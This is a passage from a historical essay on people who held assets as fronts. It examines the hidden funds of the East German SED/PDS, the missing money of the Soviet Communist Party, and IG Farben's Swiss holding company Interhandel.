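A few entries suggest some cooperation. The owners of a Berlin travel agency and of a hotel company in Kleinmachnow reached agreements with the Treuhand and in 1998 were still repaying their debts, in instalments due to end in 1999 and 2002. A Berlin security firm obtained its release on terms that included deductions from someone's wages. But people can agree to repay a loan without admitting that they held the company for someone else.

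There is better evidence that the founders and the party's leaders hid the party's ownership. Where investigators could prove a trust only by searching a notary's office, the founders had evidently not disclosed it. The party had transferred its shares in Genex, which handled gift parcels from the West, and in the press agency Panorama to the two companies' general directors. According to the UKPV, Gysi said publicly in May 1990 that both companies had become state property, when in fact the new shareholders held the shares in trust for the party.

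No entry shows that a founder broke with the party and claimed a firm. The two firms whose orders were lifted are the most likely cases, but the annex gives no reason for lifting either order, and it lists one firm's proceeds under a related company that the Treuhand liquidated. The lawsuits are little help because a front still loyal to the party had as much reason to sue as one trying to keep the firm, as in Steindling's case.

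For most of the 61 firms, the front's choice is unknown. The commission began identifying firms at the end of 1990, while the party was still active and many founders still depended on it for their jobs, so they had little time or reason to defect. The commission's list also relies heavily on payments that left a trace. The commission never fully established where the party's cash had gone, so the list may omit fronts who received cash.

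### Putnik and the Islamische Religionsgemeinschaft

In the autumn of 1990, months after the freeze, party officials tried to move DM 107 million out of Germany. They used fake invoices from Putnik, a company that supposedly belonged to the Soviet Communist Party, and sent the money to accounts in Oslo and Utrecht. The UKPV wrote in 1998 that the plan was to hide the money in the Soviet Union, but the final report to the Deutscher Bundestag describes secret funds held mainly in Norway. Investigators uncovered the scheme, and the Treuhand recovered the whole sum, which had grown with interest to DM 141 million by the end of 1997.

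The people who moved the money appear to have been acting for the party, since its own officials had sent them. The real test of their loyalty would have come later, because the invoices recorded the party money as payment of a debt to Putnik. Anyone who controlled the foreign accounts could have used the invoices to claim that the money was rightly Putnik's, and the PDS could have disputed this only by confessing to the fraud. The recipients therefore had a stronger claim on paper than the party did, but the scheme unravelled before anyone could take advantage of it.

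In the spring of 1990, the party gave 75 million East German marks to the Islamische Religionsgemeinschaft, a newly founded Muslim religious community. The UKPV lists the payment as a donation, alongside 250 million marks for the Humboldt University in Berlin and 55 million for a foundation that published the collected works of Marx and Engels. The Treuhand's successor agency obtained all three donations after court disputes. By the end of 1997, it had received about DM 58 million from the religious community, including interest.

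It is unclear whether the community was a front. If the payment was a real gift, the community owed the party nothing and was defending its own money. But the payment was very large for an organisation that had only just been founded, and a party that wanted the community to hold money for it would also have called the payment a donation. The commission's summary mentions no trust declaration in this case, which is some evidence that the payment was a gift.

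### Schalck-Golodkowski's party firms

Another group of companies, the so-called party firms in the West, earned hard currency for the SED and helped fund communist parties in other countries. Kommerzielle Koordinierung, the office behind East Germany's semi-secret trading network, managed them under Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski. After 1989 it was unclear whether the firms belonged to the party or the state, and so whose fronts they were. The PDS said it had given them up to the state but offered no proof.

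The commission questioned Schalck-Golodkowski and investigated at length but could not decide. In 1993 it agreed to a compromise with the finance ministry and the Treuhand, under which the estimated proceeds of DM 149 million went into the federal budget for social services and youth work in eastern Germany.

In late 1994, a trust declaration from 1969 turned up in the files of a notary named Kaul. In it, Schalck-Golodkowski confirmed that Rexim, a Swiss company with about 14 million francs on its balance sheet in 1991, belonged to the SED. The document still proved who owned Rexim after 25 years, but the compromise had already settled where the money would go.

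### What the state recovered, and what it never found

By the end of 2005 the German authorities had secured €1.6 billion from East Germany's parties and mass organisations, including €1.17 billion from the SED/PDS. Most of the Novum money arrived later and is not included in these figures. The recovery effort, including the Treuhand's share of the work, cost about 8% of the assets it brought in.

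By 1998 the authorities had secured about DM 325 million that was held abroad or had foreign links, mainly the proceeds of Schalck-Golodkowski's firms and the Putnik money. They also secured most of what the trustee of 30 May 1990 held. That trustee had moved DM 14.2 million to Luxembourg, which the party's books recorded as support for left-wing movements abroad, and had run a network of companies under a Swiss parent, with offshoots in Liechtenstein, Ireland, Gibraltar and elsewhere. In July 1990 the party had assured the commission that it owned nothing abroad. The trustee seems to have stayed loyal to the party after it lost power, at least until the investigators arrived.

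The commission made foreign assets its priority only in 1998 and 1999, and this later search recovered nothing except in the case of Novum. According to the account given to the Bundestag, the commission had dealt with assets inside Germany first. By the time it turned to assets abroad, many of the periods for which banks and trading companies had to keep their records had run out, some by 1995 and others by 2000. Part of the money had probably left through chains of real or fictitious goods deals across several borders, arranged by traders who had learned these methods while evading Western embargoes.

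The commission also had no powers in other countries, so it had to ask foreign authorities for legal assistance. They found the unusual German law behind its requests hard to follow. A joint inquiry with Hungary, agreed between the two heads of government, also failed. From 2000 the secretariat had only 8 to 13 people for all of this work. The commission sensibly started in Germany, where most of the assets were, but this helped any front abroad who simply waited for the records to expire.

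In 1994 the commission and the Treuhand offered up to DM 5 million for tips about unknown assets. They received some useful leads but recovered no hidden assets as a result. Under the simple model, the offer probably would not have tempted the fronts themselves, because someone holding DM 50 million would have been giving it up for at most a tenth of its value while the chance of discovery was falling every year.

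The PDS, meanwhile, signed away its foreign assets in 1992, including any still undiscovered. On 18 July 1995 it settled with the authorities before a Berlin court, withdrew its lawsuits and permanently gave up all the old assets of the SED. It got back four properties, some works of art and valuables, and its office equipment. In exchange for ending the dispute, the authorities excused it from repaying the old money it had wrongly spent, mostly in 1990.

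These agreements may have mattered more than the party's loss of power to any front still secretly holding party money. The PDS still existed, but it could no longer lawfully claim the money or admit to wanting it. A front could keep it with little to fear from the party and, over time, less to fear from the state. When the commission recommended its own closure in 2006, it believed it had found most of the party's wealth but not all of it, and nobody has established who has the rest.

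## The missing money of the Soviet Communist Party

Russian investigators who went after the money of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) had much less to go on than the German authorities, who could read their former ruling party's books and its banks' records. The CPSU ruled until August 1991, and in its last two years it put money into hundreds of new banks and companies. Estimates of what it hid abroad run as high as $100 billion, but investigators secured about $26 million in hard currency.

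The best public record of the search is the transcript of a parliamentary hearing held on 10 February 1992. The Russian parliament never published it, but the American editor J. Michael Waller included a translation in *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996). The main witness was Yevgeny Lisov, Russia's deputy prosecutor general.

### A party with its own budget

The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, studied the party's financial files and found that the party ran on a real budget, which matters for estimating how much it could have saved. In 1948 the Central Committee's treasurer told regional officials that they would have to rely on membership dues and the profits of party publishing houses. The state capped its subsidy at 25%. The newspaper *Pravda* provided 2% of the party's revenue in the 1940s and 17% by the 1960s.

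By the mid-1960s many party organisations earned more than the Central Committee let them spend. The surplus went into an emergency fund outside the budget, and this fund grew about four times as fast as the state's revenues. The party's budgets do not show how large its savings were by 1991 or where the money went.

Those savings were mostly in rubles, which were of little use abroad. To build up a fortune in a Swiss bank, the party needed hard currency, and it relied on the state for that. Alexei Surkov, the deputy who led the parliamentary inquiry into party money, put the hard-currency dues from members working abroad at only 1.5 million. State funds covered about 90% of the party's subsidies to communists in other countries.

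The line between party and state was also blurred at the top. According to The Moscow Times' *Party Kept Governing, Court Told*, Gorbachev approved a government sale of gold and diamonds in May 1990 while acting as leader of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Anyone looking for "party money" from those years therefore first has to decide which money belonged to the party.

### The plan of August 1990

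In August 1990 the party's deputy general secretary, Vladimir Ivashko, set out a plan to protect its assets, which Boris Yeltsin, then leader of the Russian republic, wanted to tax. Yasmann and Waller (1995), in *Russia's Great Criminal Revolution*, quote a Central Committee text of that year on "emergency measures" for the party's business activity. It proposed new foundations and associations, with as few visible ties to the Central Committee as possible, as the core of an "invisible" party economy. The party would also merge into existing joint ventures, set up a bank that could deal in hard currency, and invest in foreign firms run by its friends.

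Nikolai Kruchina, who had managed the party's money and property since 1983, was responsible for much of the work. On 11 July 1991 Gorbachev signed a resolution that let Kruchina's department set up companies and joint ventures and place party funds in banks. At about the same time, Kruchina told a newspaper that the party took no part in commercial companies. Investigators later found party deposits in at least half a dozen banks.

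Colonel Leonid Veselovsky, a KGB officer who specialised in international economics, worked on the foreign side. He returned to Moscow from a posting in Portugal in November 1990. In a report the following year, he described ways to get party money out of the country. The money would go to trusted persons and friendly firms, to provide for the party's leaders if they lost power. Two weeks before the coup, he left the KGB for the Swiss office of Seabeco, a trading company run by the businessman Boris Birshtein. He may have gone there to carry out the scheme, or to take a better job while he could.

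National Observer's *Moscow's Gold* (1999) quotes Anatoly Smirnov's account of a similar plan by his superior, Valentin Falin, who headed the party's International Department. According to Smirnov, Falin wanted to send the department's hard currency through KGB channels to a Swiss bank, the Banca del Gottardo, where professionals whom the Central Committee trusted would handle it. KGB leaders approved the plan. But the money was still in Moscow when the party fell, so at least one of these schemes never got as far as needing a front.

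The trusted persons had reasons to stay loyal to the party. Many were members whose careers had depended on it, and some presumably believed in it. Officials also controlled the licences and access to raw materials that a business needed. The KGB was watching too. One of its former colonels, Viktor Kichikhin, said that his directorate had set up most of the Soviet-Western joint ventures of 1989 and 1990, apart from those the Central Committee founded itself.

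Konstantin Borovoi, who founded a commodities exchange in Moscow, described how independent firms came under the same control. Racketeers put pressure on a firm, the KGB offered to help, and its officers then joined the management or became close to it. Soon afterwards the firm received remarkably generous export licences. If he was right, the party's fronts depended at least as much on the KGB, which would outlast the party, as on the party itself.

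### The coup and the deaths of the treasurers

On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Gorbachev, but they gave up within three days. Yeltsin suspended the CPSU's activity, transferred its property to the state by decree on 25 August, and dissolved it in Russia on 6 November. Its leaders had a few days to prepare for losing the property, whereas the East German party had months.

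Kruchina fell to his death from a window five days after the coup failed. That November, Time's *Desperately Seeking Rubles* reported that his predecessor, Georgy Pavlov, had died the same way six weeks after him. Dmitri Lisovolik, a former deputy head of the International Department, then also fell from a window. Lisov told parliament that Kruchina had killed himself. Surkov hinted that he doubted it, but offered no evidence of murder.

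The deaths greatly strengthened the legend of the party gold, but they are weak evidence that the gold existed, since officials facing disgrace and prosecution might kill themselves whether or not they were guarding a fortune. Kruchina and Pavlov had run the party's finances one after the other, so their deaths made any front they had dealt with personally much safer.

Lisovolik's death seemed especially suspicious because investigators had recently found $600,000 in Falin's office. According to Lisov, the Polish communists had borrowed about $1.2 million from the CPSU, and this was the half they had repaid.

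Some party property had no owner for a while. The Central Committee had its own tailor's shop, with enough cloth to last three years. The party stopped running it and the new state did not take it over. The manager had never been a front, but he seems to have realized quickly that nobody was in charge. He rented the equipment to private cooperatives and took 20,000 rubles in bribes, according to Lisov, before investigators froze the shop and prosecutors charged him.

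### What the prosecutors found

While investigating the coup, Lisov's office gathered material on Kruchina that led it to open a separate case on party finances on 10 October 1991. Within four months it had traced party property worth about seven billion rubles, of which 2.5 billion was real estate. The rest was in banks and companies, and Lisov said his team knew the sums to the last kopek and had frozen them. The party had placed one billion rubles with Avtobank and 500 million each with the Trade Union Bank and Unicom Bank.

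The "invisible" economy was not very hard to detect, at least inside Russia, because the party had acted in a hurry and bank deposits leave records.

Smirnov had charge of $14.6 million in hard currency cash and $11.5 million on deposit, which the International Department used to support foreign communists. He told the hearing that he had taken steps to hand over all of it once he read Yeltsin's decree of 25 August. He also ignored an order from Falin to destroy the department's papers and gave them to a weekly newspaper. This is a clear case of surrender, though Smirnov was a custodian of the party's own funds and had never claimed to own them.

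Those papers and others showed that a larger sum was gone because the party had already spent it. Over ten years it had sent between $200 million and $250 million to foreign parties and movements, including $24 million to the French communists and $21 million to the American ones. The procedure was always much the same. An official telephoned the Foreign Trade Bank, which sent over the cash, and a KGB courier took it abroad. The recipient signed a receipt, which the KGB sent back to Moscow for the files.

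About two months before the coup, Kruchina's department also put 700 million rubles into the account of the party committee for the armed forces, which was to use the money to set up businesses. By the time the inquiry reached the account, Surkov said, little more than 40 million was left. The rest had gone to at least a dozen organisations, and perhaps several dozen.

These firms are the best candidates for fronts that kept party money. At the hearing, the chairman read out a question about companies that admitted receiving CPSU funds but refused to return them. Lisov replied that his team had not tried to collect the money and that he doubted the Finance Ministry had either. The managers were furious about the freeze, which had stopped them doing business. Lisov had let some of the more reliable companies keep operating in return for firm guarantees that they would repay on demand.

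Even a firm that repaid the party's money could have profited greatly from inflation. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold during 1992, so a company that had put ten million rubles of party money into buildings or oil in January could have repaid every ruble in December and returned less than a twentieth of the original value. The frozen deposits, meanwhile, lost their value under state control. By the time of the hearing, the Finance Ministry had still not taken them over, and none of the money had reached the pensioners and orphans it was meant for.

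### Why the searches stopped

The investigators were short of money. Lisov's people received 25 rubles a day for expenses when a hotel room cost 100, and two of them went home because they could not afford to stay. Lisov asked for 4.3 million rubles to keep the work going for six months, less than a thousandth of what his team had already traced, but parliament never provided it.

Foreign banks did not help Lisov. Officials in countries such as Switzerland and Finland told him they would discuss an account only if he could name its owner and accuse that person of a crime, but he needed the account records to identify the owner.

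The investigators also struggled to get into the archives at home. Surkov believed that the foreign intelligence service, formerly part of the KGB, had detailed records of the party's operations abroad, and he appealed to its director, Yevgeny Primakov, to open them. The parliamentary commission was due to close that week. Its chairman, Lev Ponomarev, later told Waller that Primakov had asked the speaker of parliament to shut it down. When it closed, the prosecutors had not yet questioned any former Politburo member about the money.

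In early 1992 the finance minister, Yegor Gaidar, hired Kroll Associates, a private New York investigation firm that had already searched for the fortunes of Ferdinand Marcos and Saddam Hussein. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Goes After 'Party Gold'*, Kroll was to trace all the hard currency that had left Russia illegally, not just the party's money. Officials put the illegal outflow at $6–8 billion for 1991 alone, and unofficial estimates went up to $14 billion.

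State companies were responsible for much of this. They routinely asked foreign customers to pay into accounts abroad, and even Moscow's reformist city government reportedly wanted its tenants to send their rent to a bank in Cyprus. Some of the money may have been the Party's, but nobody knew how much.

Kroll gave up in early 1994. One of its investigators told reporters that the firm's findings had raised suspicions about certain people and institutions, but that nobody followed them up after the firm sent them to Moscow. Kroll had evidently found something, but it may not have involved the Communist Party, since most of the money the firm was looking for did not.

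### From millions to billions

Waller had no doubt that the party had stolen billions, but in his introduction to the *Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* he expressed surprise that the investigators could document only a few million dollars, most of it given to foreign parties. His own transcript shows that this figure is too low, but the gap between the documented sums and the billions he believed stolen is still enormous.

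| Amount | What it was | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion rubles | Property, deposits and stakes in firms | Prosecutors traced it |
| $26 million | Hard currency in Moscow | Smirnov handed it over |
| $200–250 million | Payments to foreign parties over ten years | Party files and receipts |
| $12 billion | Proceeds of a secret sale of 280 billion rubles | Claim by Yeltsin's press secretary |
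| $15–50 billion | Deposits in Western banks | Estimate in *Forbes* |
| $100 billion | Some 700 foreign accounts | Statement attributed to investigators |

The claim about a secret ruble sale looks doubtful because the party would have needed 280 billion rubles for the sale, 40 times the value of all the property that Lisov's team traced.

The *Forbes* estimate shows how a rumour can come to be presented as a finding. Surkov told the hearing that, according to the magazine, the party had moved at least 60 tonnes of gold abroad and had $15–50 billion in Western banks. When Yasmann and Waller quoted this passage three years later, they left out the reference to *Forbes*, so the estimate reads as a parliamentary investigator's own conclusion. Lisov, who was running the criminal case, told the same hearing that he had no convincing evidence that any gold had gone abroad.

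The state's missing gold has a partly innocent explanation. Western analysts had put Soviet reserves at 2,500 to 3,500 tons, but a former prime minister said the country had only 784 tons in January 1990. By September 1991 it had 240. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Sold Off Two-Thirds of Gold Reserves*, the government's chief economist said the state had sold 470 tons in a year, largely to pay for imports. Those sales cover most of the fall, but the mines were also producing new gold, so the figures do not fully account for what was lost.

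In any case, the gold would not account for the larger estimates. The chief economist valued the 240 tons at $2.7 billion. At that price, the 60 tonnes in the *Forbes* estimate would have been worth about $700 million.

Later scandals added to the confusion. FIMACO, a Jersey company founded in November 1990, often appears in stories about party money. In 1999 Russia's chief prosecutor said that about $50 billion had passed to it from the central bank between 1993 and 1998. But the transfers he described were of central bank money, and they began more than a year after the CPSU was gone.

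### Bank Rossiya

The party's money can be traced through only a few named institutions. One is Bank Rossiya, which opened in Leningrad in 1990 with money from the local party. After the coup, a group of entrepreneurs took it over, including the physicist Yury Kovalchuk and the former diplomat Vladimir Yakunin. Kovalchuk recalled in a documentary film that they had obtained a loan and put it into a small bank with a pretentious name and no furniture.

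They also had friends in the city government. The trade magazine Financial Advisor, drawing on the city's archives, reported that the mayor, Anatoly Sobchak, told his aide Vladimir Putin to open an account there. The city opened at least three, one of which held as much as 44 million rubles of former Communist Party funds.

Financial Advisor converts the deposit to $76 million at the official exchange rate of 58 kopeks to the dollar. That figure is badly misleading because hardly anyone could buy dollars at that rate. The supposed secret sale of party rubles implies a rate of about 23 rubles to the dollar. At that rate the account held less than $2 million, though this was still useful to a bank that could not afford chairs.

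The bank ended up with Kovalchuk's group, and in 1997 the oil trader Gennady Timchenko and his partners bought a quarter of it. The new owners gained from their connections with the party's successor, but the evidence does not show that they were fronts who took the bank from the party. They came in after the party had fallen, and there is no sign that they had ever promised to hold anything for it. The 44 million rubles were in an account that the city had opened, so by then the successor had the money.

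### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for the missing money is that fronts kept a large hoard. The party could no longer reward or punish them, the men who knew most about its finances were dead, and the state was making little effort to find the money. Russian prosecutors counted more than 100 banks and businesses that party officials had founded in Moscow, and 600 across Russia. Some of the people running them almost certainly took money for themselves.

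The party's fronts mostly had rubles, buildings and good connections inside Russia. These could be worth a lot to someone who used them well in 1992, and some of today's fortunes may have started that way. The Hoover Institution thinks that the party's emergency fund helped to found the wealth of many "new Russian" families, but adds that how this happened is not yet known. A stake in a Moscow bank is also very different from billions of dollars in Switzerland. Nobody has publicly matched a named front abroad to a large sum that belonged to the party.

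Another possibility is that security officers kept control of the money. Yasmann and Waller make the best case for this. The KGB ran the couriers, helped create the joint ventures, and had its people in the new banks. The security director of the Russian banks' association said that about half of the banks' security chiefs had come from the KGB. One former KGB general called the whole process an organised retreat, carried out less for the party's sake than for self-preservation.

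Primakov's refusal to help fits this explanation, but he had another reason to refuse. The receipts in his archives would have identified officers who had carried cash to foreign parties. Some of them were still abroad, and Smirnov warned the hearing that they could come to harm. Primakov would probably have kept the files closed even if there had been no money to protect.

Mikhail Lyubimov, a retired KGB officer who used to deliver the payments, doubted that the agency could have run secret accounts for the party's leaders. He said a telegram about one would have passed through two code clerks, who might have told their friends. If such accounts existed, he thought a single person might have been in charge of them. That would have made the secret easier to keep, but knowledge of the accounts could easily have been lost with that person.

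The presence of KGB officers in a company doesn't show whose money was in it. Many officers were in the "active reserve", holding ordinary jobs while still serving. Yasmann and Waller concede that an outsider could not tell whether such an officer was working for the service or for himself. If he was working for the service, his principal had survived the collapse under a new name and could still punish him.

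It is also possible that most of the hoard never existed. The rumours combine largely unrelated things, including state gold sold to pay for imports, export earnings that factory managers left abroad, subsidies that foreign communists had long since spent, and guesses in magazines. The party kept receipts even for money it smuggled, so if it had sent out tens of billions through the same channels, some of the receipts should have surfaced by now. Belykh (2019), in *On the Task of Creating a Financial History of the CPSU*, calls the vanished party gold one of the two best-known myths about the party's finances.

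No one searched properly, which weakens this argument. The prosecutors ran short of money, the intelligence archives stayed closed, and National Observer reports that Ivashko ordered some 25 million files destroyed before the coup. Officials who meant to hide a fortune would also have avoided the usual receipts.

The party probably never hid tens of billions of dollars. It may well have hidden a smaller sum, perhaps hundreds of millions, and fronts and security officers could both have ended up with parts of it. That figure is a guess based mainly on how little hard currency the party had of its own. A great deal of money certainly left the Soviet Union in its last years, but most of the people who took it were stealing from the state and had never been the party's fronts.

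### Why the case does not count as keeping

The Soviet case has many suspects and some well-documented sums, but almost no evidence connects one to the other. An exception is the $26 million, which had a named custodian who surrendered it. There is no published list of the firms that refused to return party rubles, and nobody has established whether they had taken the money as a loan, a share purchase or a secret trust.

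The firms' motives are just as unclear. In early 1992 a front could not be sure that the party was finished. Communists were already regrouping, and later that year the Constitutional Court heard a case on whether the ban on the party was lawful. Someone who refused to hand over party money might have been keeping it for himself or for comrades who hoped to come back. Surkov suspected it was being kept for the comrades, and appealed to communist members of parliament to say whether it was being hidden for them.

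No one has established what happened to most of the party gold, so the case, though famous, is not a clear example of fronts who kept everything. If the hoard was mostly imaginary, the fronts had little to keep, and if the KGB's successors controlled it, the fronts were never free to decide what to do with it. Belykh argues that historians could still work out what happened, because many of the archives are open and many former party officials were still alive in 2019.

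## IG Farben and its Swiss holding company Interhandel

IG Farben, a German group that was the world's largest chemical company until 1945, held its American factories through a company in Basel called I.G. Chemie, later renamed Interhandel. The Swiss company was well known, and the dispute was over whether it was still a front after the two cut their formal ties in June 1940. After Germany's defeat, Interhandel argued for nearly twenty years that the break had been genuine and that the American business was its own. It won a large settlement, and IG Farben's liquidators got none of it.

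### Control through a contract

IG Farben set up I.G. Chemie in 1928 to own its businesses abroad. I.G. Chemie's main asset was more than 90% of General Aniline & Film (GAF), an American maker of dyes and photographic supplies. At first I.G. Chemie openly stressed its German connection to make its shares more attractive. The broadest account of companies like I.G. Chemie is *Switzerland, National Socialism and the Second World War* (2002) by the Independent Commission of Experts, which the Swiss parliament created in 1996 and gave access to private company archives.

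The Swiss government's pleadings in the International Court of Justice's *Interhandel Case* describe the 1929 contract that tied the two companies together. IG Farben guaranteed I.G. Chemie's ordinary shareholders the same dividend it paid its own. In return, it could demand at any time that I.G. Chemie hand over any or all of its holdings at book value, the figure in the company's accounts. IG Farben could therefore take back the American factories whenever it liked, so it mattered little who owned I.G. Chemie's shares.

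As war approached, this contract became dangerous because the United States could seize enemy property in wartime, and any American official who read the contract would see that GAF was effectively German. Hermann Schmitz, who ran IG Farben and also chaired I.G. Chemie, had faced this problem before. In *Nicht ohne meine Tochter*, the journalist Shraga Elam (1999) writes that Schmitz had protected an earlier employer's American assets after the First World War by presenting a Swiss straw company as their owner.

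### The break of June 1940

According to the Swiss government, I.G. Chemie pushed for the break and IG Farben resisted. German currency controls had made it hard for IG Farben to pay the guaranteed dividend, so I.G. Chemie was getting little in return for the option it had granted. An American boycott of German goods in November 1938 gave I.G. Chemie another reason to end the arrangement.

IG Farben refused in March 1939. That September, as war began, it let its option be reduced to a right of first refusal, and in June 1940 it gave up the contract entirely. It also sold I.G. Chemie 50,000 German-held shares in the Swiss company itself for ten million francs and some German securities. The shareholders approved the cancellation on 29 June, on the understanding that it carried no additional clauses. Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, lists Felix Iselin as the new chairman from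 1940.

Hundreds of German companies were applying to disguise their foreign property around this time. Typically a neutral buyer took over the shares, often on credit, and secretly agreed to sell them back later. The agreement could be anything from a signed contract to a few spoken words. German guidelines of September 1939 recommended that companies drop their formal links with foreign branches, as long as they kept enough influence in some other way.

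I.G. Chemie seems to have made no buy-back agreement. The Independent Commission of Experts concluded that IG Farben had relied on its own power to shape events and had hoped that the Swiss and American businesses would rejoin it after the war. This was reasonable in June 1940. France had signed an armistice a week before the shareholders voted, and a holding company in Basel could hardly have refused IG Farben in a Europe run from Berlin. In terms of the simple model, the principal looked so likely to be able to reward and punish after the war that it could do without a trust declaration.

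### Why the United States seized GAF anyway

The US Treasury seized the GAF shares on 16 February 1942, ten weeks after the country entered the war, treating them as property owned by IG Farben or held for its benefit. In its pleadings before the International Court of Justice, the US government called Interhandel a "cloak" for IG Farben and said GAF's products were of prime importance to the armed services and the war industries.

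The US government had good reason for suspicion even without a secret agreement. The Swiss government itself accepted that IG Farben had controlled GAF through I.G. Chemie until 1940 and had direct contracts with GAF, including some on patents, until 1941. Most of I.G. Chemie's preference shares belonged to a Zurich company whose Swiss owners had bought their stakes partly on credit. Greutert, the Basel bank that had handled I.G. Chemie's share issue, controlled one of the lenders. IG Farben had helped build up this group of Swiss shareholders in the late 1930s.

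In a 1952 case about another Swiss company with German ties, the US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to show that an enemy had used its power over a company, only that the power existed (judgment reproduced on FindLaw). By that standard, cancelling a contract would not have saved GAF if IG Farben still had power over it through friends in Basel.

Leading groups in Switzerland and the United States assumed that such a clean break, with no buy-back agreement, must conceal a secret deal.

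### Interhandel's claim to be independent

In February 1945 Switzerland froze German assets on its territory, so it had to decide whether I.G. Chemie was German. Auditors from the Swiss Compensation Office, the agency responsible, examined the company that summer and reported that it had separated completely from IG Farben in 1940. American officials replied that they had found proof in Germany that it had not. The Swiss provisionally froze the company in October and carried out a second audit, which officially reached the same conclusion as the first.

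The two governments then spent years asking for each other's evidence. In August 1946 the Compensation Office complained that the Americans had still not shown it the promised documents, and the Swiss legation repeated the complaint in June 1947. Swiss officials refused to open Interhandel's files to American investigators. When a Swiss review body lifted the freeze in January 1948, the US government replied that the decision had no effect on property in the United States.

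Interhandel sued for the return of the shares in October 1948 and put their value at more than $100 million. The company stated in its complaint that it had owned the shares since before the seizure and had never been an enemy of the United States. Its manager, Walter Germann, swore that the complaint was true. Lower courts dismissed the suit, and in 1957 the Supreme Court agreed to review the dismissal. In 1960 an appeals court judge, Danaher, was still dealing with the case.

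In October 1957, the Swiss government asked the International Court of Justice, on Interhandel's behalf, to rule that the United States must return the assets. In *Interhandel (Switzerland v. United States of America)*, the court found the application inadmissible on 21 March 1959 because Interhandel had not exhausted its remedies in American courts. The court did not decide whether the company's 1940 break with IG Farben was genuine.

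The Union Bank of Switzerland, one of the two banks that merged to form UBS in 1998, took over most of Interhandel's shares, starting in 1958. In 1963 it reached a compromise with the US Justice Department, under which the American government would auction GAF and the two sides would split the proceeds. The Independent Commission of Experts puts the bank's share at about 40%, while Elam puts it at about 45%. The auction took place in 1965 and brought the bank some 515 million francs, according to Elam. Swissinfo's *Fagan sues UBS* (2004) dates the acquisition of Interhandel to 1967, presumably because the bank took over the rest of the company that year.

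### IG Farben's liquidators sue

The Allies broke up IG Farben after the war, and its successors in West Germany were BASF, Bayer and Hoechst. The remnant was a company in liquidation that dealt with outstanding claims, including those of IG Farben's former slave labourers. In November 1948, Max Ott, who headed the Compensation Office's department for German assets, warned that once Allied pressure eased, a number of Germans might claim "that we robbed them".

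The liquidators raised claims from 1958, but for many years their annual reports did not mention Interhandel. They may have seen little point in pressing the matter during the American suit, since any proof that Interhandel was theirs would also have supported the US government's case.

In the 1980s they sued the bank in Germany. To win, they had to show that Interhandel had remained IG Farben's property, as the US government had always maintained and Interhandel had denied under oath. They lost in Karlsruhe in 1988. UBS later said that the court had found no evidence of German ownership.

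By 1999, according to the German weekly Jungle World, the liquidators had for about two years again been listing the Interhandel money as a foreign asset to be reclaimed. They filed for insolvency in December 2003. Two months later the American lawyer Ed Fagan announced a $35 billion suit against UBS on behalf of IG Farben's shareholders, but the New York court told Swissinfo that nobody had filed a complaint.

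### Was the separation genuine?

Elam argues that Interhandel's separation from IG Farben was a disguise and that Swiss officials knew it. By his account, Albert Rees, a young auditor who worked on both Swiss investigations, found clear German domination of Interhandel and documented it in a report of more than 500 pages. Ott and a senior diplomat, Walter Stucki, then ensured that the official conclusion was the opposite. When the liquidators sued in the 1980s, the Swiss government closed the Interhandel files again and forbade Rees and a former diplomat to testify in Germany. If this account is right, the 1988 judgment is weak evidence that the separation was genuine, because the court did not hear two of the people most likely to contradict it.

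Swiss officials also had a motive to treat Interhandel as Swiss. Switzerland would then not have to liquidate it under its May 1946 agreement with the Allies, and would have a claim to one of the larger chemical businesses in America. The American government had the opposite interest, since it had already taken the shares and wanted to keep them.

The Independent Commission of Experts, which had less at stake, mostly supported the official Swiss conclusion. It found that the two audits had documented close ties up to the first part of the war, but only weak signs of dependence after the spring of 1940. The auditors had found none of the documents that usually revealed disguised ownership, such as repurchase options or hidden side agreements. This may contradict Rees less than it seems to, since a long report on German domination could mostly cover the years before 1940.

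A written agreement would probably have been found, because the Allies occupied the whole of Germany, captured many documents about disguised companies and arrested IG Farben's top managers. American officials said they had conclusive proof, but the Swiss never received it, and after the settlement no American court had to weigh it. A spoken promise could have stayed hidden, because there would have been no record of it for auditors or occupying armies to find.

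The break was probably legally real, but the people who made it probably expected to reverse it. IG Farben gave up an option on a business worth more than $100 million and received little beyond release from a dividend guarantee it could barely honour. It might have accepted these terms because it expected to lose the business otherwise or because it expected to get the business back, and in June 1940 it had reason to expect both.

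### How the disguise became the truth

After Germany's defeat, the Swiss shareholders could recover the American factories only by insisting that they owed IG Farben nothing. A payment to the liquidators, or even a private letter acknowledging a debt, could have lost them the case. Interhandel had to claim that it owned the factories itself, whereas Steindling, in the dispute over Novum, could name a different principal.

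A loyal front would also have had to make the same claims in court until the settlement of 1963. By then, most of the shares belonged to a bank that had bought them long after 1940. Even if someone in Basel had made Schmitz a promise, there is no sign that the bank took it on. The Swiss shareholders who controlled the company at the end of the war had shown no wish to honour such a promise either. According to the Independent Commission of Experts, they wanted to hear no more about the ambiguous parts of the company's history.

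If Interhandel was still a front for IG Farben after June 1940, its owners kept about 40% of the assets, the share the Americans let them have. Otherwise, they were defending their own property. Their conduct after 1945 doesn't show which is true, because they would have acted the same way in either case.

A principal that foresees this has to choose between two risks. If it signs a secret buy-back agreement, the victors may find the agreement and take everything. If it signs nothing, the front is more likely to fend off the victors but has no obligation to return the assets. As an invented example, suppose the victors have a 60% chance of finding an agreement, and a front without one has a 70% chance of fending them off. The principal then recovers its assets 40% of the time with an agreement, so it does better without one only if a successful front would return the assets more than 57%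 of the time. IG Farben could well have believed in 1940 that the real chance of return was higher than that, but by 1948 it was probably close to zero.

Some German owners with better evidence of a promise did recover money. Two Swiss insurers, Union Rück and Schweizerische National, had separated from their German parents around the start of the war. In the early 1950s they had to pay the former parents millions, because the documents supported the Germans' argument that the separation had been conditional.

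Theodor Kaiser, a former confectioner from near Stuttgart, sold his holding company Orion to a Swiss group in 1939 for much less than it was worth. Kaiser said that Carl Spahn, the Zurich lawyer behind the purchase, had promised orally to return the shares after the war or pay the difference. Spahn denied that the sale was a disguise, but the Compensation Office found that he had backdated the papers. The Swiss authorities let the sale stand, which kept Orion's foreign branches out of Allied hands, but they made Spahn pay a large additional sum into the pool of German assets. A few years later, Kaiser got most of his money back.

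## The associates of Ferdinand Marcos

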